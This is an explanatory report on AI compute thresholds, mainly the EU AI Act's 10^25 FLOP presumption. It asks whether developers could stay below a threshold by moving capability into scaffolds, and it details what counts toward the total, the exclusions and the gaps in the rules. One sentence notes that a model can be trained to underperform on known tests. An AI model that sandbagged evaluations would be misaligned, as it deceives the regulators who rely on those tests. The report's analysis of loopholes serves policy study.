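# Staying below AI compute thresholds by moving capability from model weights into scaffolds

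## Compute thresholds, model weights and scaffolds

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law presumes risk or imposes duties. The most prominent one is in the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act's systemic-risk presumption, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital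 Omnibus* (2026).

The threshold measures the compute used to train a model. Much of what an AI product can do comes from the software around the model, the documents that software looks up, and extra computation while the product is running. A developer could therefore train a smaller model, stay under the threshold, and try to recover the lost ability by those other means. This raises three separate questions: whether it is technically possible, whether it would free the developer from the duties, and whether any developer does it for that reason.

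### One bug, with and without a scaffold

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. The long first stage, on broad data, is called pre-training. Shorter rounds on narrower material, called fine-tuning, usually follow. After that, the weights stay fixed. Using the finished model is called inference. The model takes in text and produces a continuation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The computation this takes is called inference compute.

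In the plain version of the task, the programmer pastes in the faulty function with a description of the problem, and the model writes a corrected function in one attempt, without running it. If the model guessed wrong about how the shop's database records a return, the repair fails, and the mistake won't show until the programmer tries the code.

The same model can also be run inside a scaffold, or harness, which is ordinary software that prompts a model repeatedly, gives it tools, stores results and checks its work. Here the scaffold first searches the shop's code for files that mention returns and places them in the model's input, a step known as retrieval. It then runs the program's tests on the model's proposed repair. When a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the next prompt and asks for another attempt. It stops when every test passes or after twenty tries. It may then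 save a note that, for instance, the database records returns as negative quantities. Such notes go in a skill store, a collection of instructions, code or past solutions that the model can use next time.

Both versions use the same model weights. The second is more likely to succeed because the model sees the relevant files, gets feedback on its errors and can try more than once. Its reliability still depends on its checks, since a repair can pass every test and be wrong in a case the tests don't cover.

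Distillation also gets more from a small model, but it does so through training. A smaller student model trains on the outputs of a larger teacher, so the gain ends up in the student's weights, although most of the computation behind it may have gone into the teacher.

The boundary between the model and the surrounding product is less settled than the example suggests. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) count the weights and source code as the "model" and everything beyond them, including calls to other models, as the "system". They add that no common distinction exists and that regulators need to supply one. By their definitions, the code runner, the retry loop and the skill store are part of the system, while the compute figure that triggers the presumption is a property of the model.

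### Counting operations

That number is measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model's weights, though laws differ on what goes into the total. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, one such chip would take about 53,000 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

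For most language models there is a short cut that needs no chips at all. In the annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The six comes from what happens to each weight at each token. Reading the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change takes about four operations more. The formula suits dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token; it overstates the figure for designs that switch on only a fraction of their weights at a time, if P stands for all of them.

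A model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is less than a fifth of the EU figure. The same model would have to train on some 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

The formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, so a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model has about a sixth of the parameters but took roughly 1.7 times the compute. A training compute threshold therefore limits the product of parameters and tokens rather than model size alone, and a developer can get under it by cutting the parameters,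 the data or both.

The alternative method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Providers may use either method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

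The formula for inference compute has a two in place of the six because inference has no backward pass. If each of the twenty attempts at the billing bug takes 5,000 tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model processes 100,000 tokens and uses about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. That is twenty times the compute of a single attempt, and one three-hundred-millionth of what training took. A developer can therefore multiply the inference compute for one task many times over and still use very little compared with training. Across a large user base, however, 300 million such repairs would use as much compute as the training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the cumulative inference compute of widely deployed systems at up to several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above their training compute.

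### Why legislators chose training compute

The AI Act's drafters originally built it around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them, without a compute threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, traces the thresholds to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the legislative process, which led lawmakers to add a parallel regime for general-purpose models. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump later revoked the order.

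Compute thresholds are attractive partly because developers can estimate training compute before the model exists. A regulator who wants precautions in place before a model reaches the public needs a measure available that early. According to Erben and colleagues, developers know the approximate parameter count and the maximum hardware available three to twelve months before training. In the last days or weeks before the start, they have a final configuration, committed resources and a high-confidence estimate of training compute. The run itself typically takes two to six months, and developers can't test what the model can do until they have spent most of the training budget.

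Outsiders can also check the figure, in principle. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they hold records from which an inspector could estimate the size of a training run without seeing the data or the weights. A regulator can compare this hardware estimate with the one from the formula and ask questions if they differ widely. Scores on capability tests are harder to verify because they depend on the choice of test and on how the evaluator prompts the model, and because a developer can train a model to underperform on a known test.

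Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. Their 2024 figures assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and leave out staff, experiments and everything after pre-training. The proportion matters more here than the dollar amounts. Because ten times the computation costs about ten times as much, a high threshold spares universities and small firms and applies to organisations that can afford to comply.

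Training compute is a useful measure only if it is related to what models can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities tend to improve too, though less smoothly. This link holds on average, but not for every model. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in a passage on a lower threshold, quoted in the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

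Heim and Koessler name another advantage of training compute, which is that it is difficult to circumvent. They argue that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer cannot simply use less training compute and keep the same capabilities. Under that condition the argument is hard to fault, but it concerns only the weights. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that some techniques raise performance by using more inference compute, so developers could shift some compute from training to inference and obtain equally capable systems with less training compute. The two positions are compatible. How much capability a developer can move in this way, and for which tasks, is an empirical question.

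### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form of an activity, but not its substance, so that it falls outside a rule or under a lighter one. Structuring is a similar practice, in which someone splits a large cash deposit into several small ones, each below the amount a bank must report. To avoid a compute threshold, a developer might move its data centres to a country with fewer rules, or divide the development work so that no single part exceeds the threshold. In the form this report covers, the developer moves some of the computation out of training while keeping the finished product as capable.

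A developer who engages in arbitrage stays below the threshold and can report every operation truthfully. This differs from the breaches that Erben and colleagues discuss, in which providers cross the threshold and conceal this by under-reporting their training compute or failing to declare a large run.

This strategy also differs from simply saving money, though that boundary is much harder to see. Suppose two companies each release a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and wrapped in a good scaffold. The first had planned a larger model but cut it back after its lawyers estimated the cost of the legal duties. The second never wanted a larger model, because its customers care about speed and a smaller one costs less per request. Both have the same compute figure and the same position under the presumption, but they would respond differently to a change in the law. If the threshold moved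 to 10^26 FLOP, the first company would return to its original plan, while the second would keep its smaller model.

Outsiders rarely get to observe that response, and a company can have more than one motive. Even the first company saves money on chips by training less. A model that sits just below a threshold is therefore weak evidence of avoidance unless something else, such as planning documents or an abrupt change of design, also suggests it. Heim and Koessler make a similar distinction for the field as a whole. When better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires, they count this as natural progress, not active circumvention. Erben and colleagues are more wary, warning that each legal definition inadvertently creates incentives for designs that comply technically while getting around the spirit of the rule. Their warning leaves open whether anyone has acted on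 those incentives.

### The factor of five

One example helps compare the techniques. A developer plans a general-purpose model that would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance 500 billion parameters trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. This scale is realistic, since Erben and colleagues put the training compute behind Tülu 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer decides to stay just under 10^25 FLOP instead. It could keep the data and shrink the model to about 100 billion parameters, or keep the parameters and cut the data to about 3.3 trillion tokens. It could also reduce each by a factor of about 2.2, which would be closer to the optimal balance of size and data under scaling laws. At Heim and Koessler's prices, chip costs would fall from about $35 million to $7 million. Fine-tuning also counts towards the EU total, so the developer cannot make up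 the lost training afterwards and remain below the threshold.

The gap is a factor of five in training compute, far more than differences between measurement methods could explain. It is not enormous by industry standards, because training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The developer has given up a little over a year of growth at that pace.

Researchers measure how much of the gap a technique recovers by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. If a retry loop improves the smaller model's success at repairing software as much as tripling its training compute would have, the gain for that task is three. For translation, the same loop may have a gain of one, meaning no improvement. A gain of five closes the gap. Two techniques with gains of 2.5 each would more than close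 it if their effects multiplied, but they may well correct the same mistakes, which would make the combined gain smaller.

The result also depends on what the smaller model has to match. A smaller model with a scaffold can more easily match the planned larger model if the larger one has no scaffold. But the developer would be unlikely to have released the larger model without one, and a rival who trains at 5 × 10^25 can write a retry loop too. If the scaffold helps both models equally, the gap between them stays the same, so the smaller model has to gain more from it to catch up.

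## What the laws count and what they leave out

The developer in the last example trains its model with just under 10^25 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^25. Under EU law, this spares it the presumption of systemic risk and a notification deadline, and it hopes to avoid the additional duties for systemic-risk models. Most of the ordinary duties still apply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose once its training compute passes 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The developer must therefore adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model unless it releases it as open source.

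### Two routes to systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, on the Commission's help site for the Act, gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the provider must supply the evidence to rebut that presumption.

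Article 51 does not presume that a model below the compute threshold lacks the capabilities that would put it in the systemic-risk class. If such a model matches the most advanced ones, it meets the capability condition, and the European Commission considers the provider's duties to begin at that moment. This is hard to apply in practice. The Act leaves the evaluation methods to delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself. Until such an act adds other triggers, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model meets the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the class. A provider whose model is below the threshold could therefore have safety duties without having to submit the notification that would normally alert the regulator.

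Such a developer would also struggle to know whether its model's capabilities counted as high-impact, because the Commission expects the qualifying level to change as the most advanced models improve. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a non-binding proposal to combine scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks into a compact measure of capability and use it to identify the leading models.

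The Commission can designate a model without waiting for such a method, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in its *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the model's reach among businesses and other users.

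Point (e) of the annex, on benchmarks and evaluations, includes the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The same phrase appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the passage of the Act's preamble that explains the classification. The Service Desk goes further in its answer on AI agents, saying that the level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. A scaffold that lets a model run code and search files is therefore relevant to whether the Commission may designate the model. A retry loop is a less obvious case because it is not a tool the model calls. It would still affect the benchmark results if evaluators tested the model inside the loop, but the annex does not require them to.

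For a developer that stays below 10^25 and lacks high-impact capabilities at the outset, the main risk from designation is having to meet the duties later. After a designation under Annex XIII, the duties apply once the Commission informs the provider, which may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A provider that crosses the threshold and fails to notify is worse off, because its duties date from the crossing and the Commission may fine it for the failure.

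The developer could also lawfully keep the larger model by training at 5 × 10^25, notifying the European Commission and arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission asks for achieved or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to include details such as the expected tool use and the length of input the model can handle. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. Planned safety measures do not help the argument, and the duties continue while the Commission decides.

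If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that had described a model with few tools and later put it inside a much more capable scaffold would probably have to notify the Commission again. A provider below the threshold can add the same scaffold without any compute-based duty to notify, so the Commission is better placed to learn about scaffolds around models already over the threshold.

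### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total covers computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission bases a general rule on the recital: providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Computation that directly changes the weights always counts.

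The provider also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples it discarded. If a model writes 100 solutions and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total, because the provider needed the full set to make the selection.

Inference can therefore count as training compute when its results feed back into the weights. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task, software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. If the model makes twenty private attempts at the billing bug during this training, all twenty probably count under the general rule, even if nineteen fail. Once the product is on sale, the same twenty attempts by the same model on the same chips add nothing to the total.

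When a developer merges models, the compute used to train each one counts toward the total. Merging two models that each took 8 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If a scaffold instead sends each question to both models and compares their answers, the models are still counted separately, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. Earlier compute also counts when a developer starts training from existing weights, so taking over a partly trained model does not restart the count.

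A provider cannot reset the total by giving an updated model a new name. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, as work on the same model. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and goes through five rounds of fine-tuning at 5 × 10^23 FLOP each reaches 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. It crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the fifth round, possibly long after its release. The Commission therefore expects providers whose first estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the lifecycle.

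The exclusions are more generous. Providers need not count compute spent on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- model evaluations, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and other purely diagnostic work;
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it;
- training the parent, or teacher, model used in distillation;
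- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

Developers could use some of these exclusions to lower their compute totals. On a literal reading, a developer could publish a synthetic data set and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total, although the Commission's reason for the exclusion concerns data whose origin is hard to establish. The exclusion for distillation is larger, because training the teacher may have taken far more compute than training the student, though the compute used to generate private teacher outputs still counts. The Commission presents the list as examples that may change as the technology evolves, so it could narrow an exclusion by revising its guidelines, without an amendment to the Act.

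The permitted error of 30% matters to anyone aiming just below the threshold, because an honest estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could correspond to a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25. The Act contains no such tolerance. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. A cautious developer would plan for just under 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so that a 30% overrun would still be below 10^25. In the running example, this raises the required reduction from a factor of five to about 6.5.

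### Computation, tools and memory at use

Neither of the Commission's lists includes the computation a finished model uses to answer its users, because the recital is limited to activities before deployment. When the scaffold for the billing bug retries a repair or saves a note, it changes no weights and produces no training data, so the model's total is the same after 300 million repairs as it was on the day of release.

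The compute count depends on where a developer keeps what the system has learned. The saved note about returns in the skill store adds nothing to the count as long as the scaffold pastes it into the model's input. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on thousands of such notes, the fine-tuning compute counts, and so does the compute used to generate the notes, unless they are public. The product might perform equally well on the shop's code either way.

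The European Commission's guidelines do not settle how to count compute spent before launch on material that ships alongside the model. For example, a developer might spend 3 × 10^24 FLOP having its model solve programming problems, then ship the solutions as a searchable library. The Commission's general rule covers everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it could extend to this compute, which is spent before deployment to make the product more capable. But the library does not change the weights, and the techniques the Commission mentions when it explains its broad notion of a model (distillation, weight compression and merging) all produce or alter weights. On the better reading, the library probably belongs to the surrounding system and its compute stays out of the total.

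The Act does regulate that surrounding system. The AI Act Service Desk says an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply. The system rules ban some kinds of harmful manipulation, require transparency towards users, and set stricter requirements for high-risk uses, such as some employment decisions. They depend on what the system does and where people use it. A more elaborate scaffold does not by itself trigger the systemic-risk duties, which fall on the model's provider.

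However, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and offers that system in the EU, the Act treats the model as placed on the market too, even if the provider sells only the finished product. The provider still has separate duties for the model, and the model still has its own compute total.

### The one-third rule

Many scaffolds come from companies that did not train the model inside them, and the European Commission has a separate test for these companies. It regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training.

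A company that only builds a scaffold does no further training, though it may run the model for months while developing its prompts and tools. If the original model is outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission defines training compute as compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights, so none of the scaffold builder's compute counts as training compute. The scaffold builder may become the provider of an AI system, while the upstream company remains the provider of the model.

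The Commission could argue that a good scaffold modifies a model, because the underlying test concerns significant changes in capability and a scaffold can bring one about. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, so the Commission has some room to depart from it. But it would have to explain how a company had modified a model without changing its weights. The Commission's reason for the rule is that modifications typically involve training on additional data, and in doubtful cases it looks at who controls the weights. A scaffold builder that uses a model through the upstream company's servers may never have access to the weights.

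The rule also leaves a gap when a company does train the model further. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The second company does not become a provider under the indicator, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the original provider did not carry out the extra training. Read literally, the guidelines require neither company to notify the Commission that the total has crossed the 10^25 threshold.

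A stricter limit applies if the company cannot learn or estimate the original model's training compute. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, that limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. This is about one-ninetieth of the true limit in the example, but a scaffold builder stays below it too, because scaffolding adds no training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

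### Thresholds outside the EU

Outside the EU, the common threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California's SB 53, a frontier-model safety law, counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It has no separate rule for distilled models. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million when the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and the distillation clause may not have survived them.

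The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not specify how to treat later fine-tuning or a distillation teacher. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by government decree, currently 10^26 operations. These duties apply to the system, which would normally include its scaffold, but only training compute counts toward the threshold.

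| Law | Threshold (operations) | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Inference and scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Counts | Private teacher outputs count; the teacher's training does not | Not in the total; tools can matter for designation |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Counts | No separate rule | Not in the total |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Probably counts, as in California | Express clause in the 2025 bill; may not have survived | Not in the total |
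| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Not specified | Not specified | Not in the total |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | Probably counts, since the total is cumulative | Not specified | Not in the total |

None of the five laws counts the compute used to run a model toward the threshold that triggers its duties. In the running example, though, only the EU threshold gives the developer a reason to train less, because the planned model, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, is already below the others. A model planned at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be five times California's threshold, just as the model in the example is five times the EU's.

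### The position in October 2026

The EU threshold has not changed. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

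The work continued into 2026 without a published result. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarized an internal Commission note seen by MLex. It reported that the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of criteria for systemic risk. A higher threshold would let developers train larger models without triggering the presumption, but only the criteria concern what surrounds the model. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

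In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text that the AI Act Service Desk published afterwards still has the 10^25 compute threshold in Article 51. No later delegated act or revised guidelines appear to have changed this by early October.

There also seems to be no public case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. This is weak evidence of how it would treat a small model in a powerful scaffold, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models was then only two months old.

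## How well training compute predicts capability

The EU's presumption rests on scaling laws. For models of one design, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible prediction error by a roughly constant fraction, so a developer can fit a curve to small runs and forecast the error of a large model before training it. But the EU law is concerned with harm, and a lower prediction error is several steps removed from a higher risk of harm.

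Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's error, lower error tends to improve its practical abilities, and better abilities tend to raise the risk. Each step has exceptions. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though further scaling reversed some of those results. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly, partly because many tests give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

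### A first filter

They still defend thresholds, but only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests should then decide which safeguards each model needs. Cruder measures should trigger cheaper and more reversible duties. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

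*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that if a registration rule catches a harmless model, the company only does some unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns much more about who is building what. It also argues that until public agencies can evaluate AI systems well, thresholds based on compute or cost may be the only workable option. This reasoning is convincing for notification, but less so for the EU's other systemic-risk duties, such as securing a model against theft, which cost much more than paperwork. Heim and Koessler accept that a filter perhaps should not decide these duties, and want the EU's codes of practice to vary them according to test results.

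A compute threshold used as a filter can catch a harmless model or miss a capable one. The argument from cost shows only that catching a harmless model is tolerable. Arbitrage leads to the second mistake, because a capable model stays below the threshold and nobody examines it more closely.

### Objections to the proxy

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Much of her evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She attributes these results to cleaner data,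 better fine-tuning and other improvements that do not depend on scale.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look. They measure model size in parameters rather than training compute, and a small model may have been trained on many more tokens than the large one it beats. Many of the pairs also come from different years, so they show that newer methods beat older ones, not that a developer can use less training compute at a given time without losing capability.

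Hooker's other objection is that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so a regulator has little basis for choosing 10^25 FLOP over a figure ten times higher or lower. She finds no clear justification for the chosen thresholds in the policies that adopted them. Some known harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorised personal data, grow with scale but already occur far below 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited function of a threshold as a first filter. This answers her objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, but regulators still need a basis for deciding where to set the filter.

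In a joint 2025 post, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, consider pre-training compute to have been a reasonable proxy when the AI Act was being drafted and pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute. They argue that there are now more ways to build a capable model, and that this creates three problems.

Some training operations now add far more capability than others. The main example is reasoning training, a late stage that teaches a model to work through problems at length. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. By one estimate, the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and the same amount of further pre-training would have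 changed almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more computation on each answer. Still, a law that adds up all training operations gives them equal weight even though their effects plainly differ.

Another problem is that the usual sum of pre-training and post-training compute leaves out compute used for teacher models, reward models and synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, a stronger model generated training material using about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, so this criticism only partly applies to it.

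Training compute is also an incomplete predictor because a finished product's abilities depend partly on its tools and inference budget. OpenAI's o3 model performs significantly better with tools than without them, though its training compute is the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could undermine training compute thresholds.

The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers still don't reject compute thresholds. They expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the highest compute budgets, which is enough for a threshold to work as a first filter. But they worry that the operations the law counts may become too small a share of what makes a model capable. If pre-training methods only became more efficient, regulators could move the threshold from time to time. But many kinds of compute now affect capability, and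 nobody yet knows how much each one contributes or how they interact.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, criticises the legal design of the EU threshold. It argues that a simple proxy leads companies and officials to work out whether a model crosses the line instead of what it can do, and that some companies may put resources into gaming the figure. The Act makes it easier to bring a model into the systemic-risk class than to get one out, so the authors infer that legislators worried most about missing dangerous models. Small models derived from large ones could be dangerous and still be missed. The authors see the threshold as useful for getting the law started and expect it to matter less as the Commission's AI Office gains experience. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host AI models for business customers, were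 among the project's supporters, though the paper gives the authors' personal views.

### Rising efficiency under a fixed threshold

The level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to also rises over time, even when nobody is trying to avoid the threshold. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and it rises as researchers find better architectures and training methods. Developers can therefore train a more capable model with the same 10^25 FLOP every year.

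Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 3,360-fold gain over roughly a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold by Ho and others. Spread evenly over ten years, these figures come to about 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placing 179 models on a single capability scale based on their scores across 38 benchmarks. In one set of estimates in their appendix, which they call unreliable, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

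| Assumed gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2.3-fold a year | About 24 months |
| 2.7-fold a year | About 19 months |
| 10-fold a year | About 8 months |

At any of these rates, the developer in the running example could close its factor-of-five gap within about two years by waiting for better methods, without using a scaffold or intending to avoid the law.

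A steady yearly rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text step by step, to the transformers behind today's language models. The switch brought a gain of roughly 350 times, and a better balance between parameters and training data added another factor of 3.7. The gains also depend on scale. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a factor of 20, less than the 32 that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have delivered over the same period. Future efficiency gains could therefore arrive in jumps and be larger for big developers than for small ones.

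A developer who waits for better training methods can catch up with today's larger models, but a rival who trains with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years will use the same methods and may well stay ahead. This matters legally because Article 51 compares a model with the most advanced ones of its day. As training becomes more efficient, 10^25 FLOP no longer corresponds to a fixed level of ability, but this need not change which models lead. How serious this is depends on the harm in question. A model that is dangerous because it can help with a particular kind of attack remains dangerous after better models overtake it, whereas new and poorly understood abilities are a concern mainly in the leading models.

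The number of models above the threshold is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Regulators therefore face pressure both to lower and to raise the threshold. Lowering it would keep it tied to a given level of ability but would bring in many smaller developers. Raising it would spare those developers but let more capable models go unexamined. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold but, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, provides no formula for doing so.

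### Expressing a technique as training compute

Efficiency gains that change how developers train are open to everyone and reduce the compute behind new models in general. The techniques that matter for arbitrage are mostly additions to a model that already exists. To compare them with training compute, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

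1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score.
3. Use the scores of plain models of different sizes to estimate the training compute C′ at which a plain model would reach that new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

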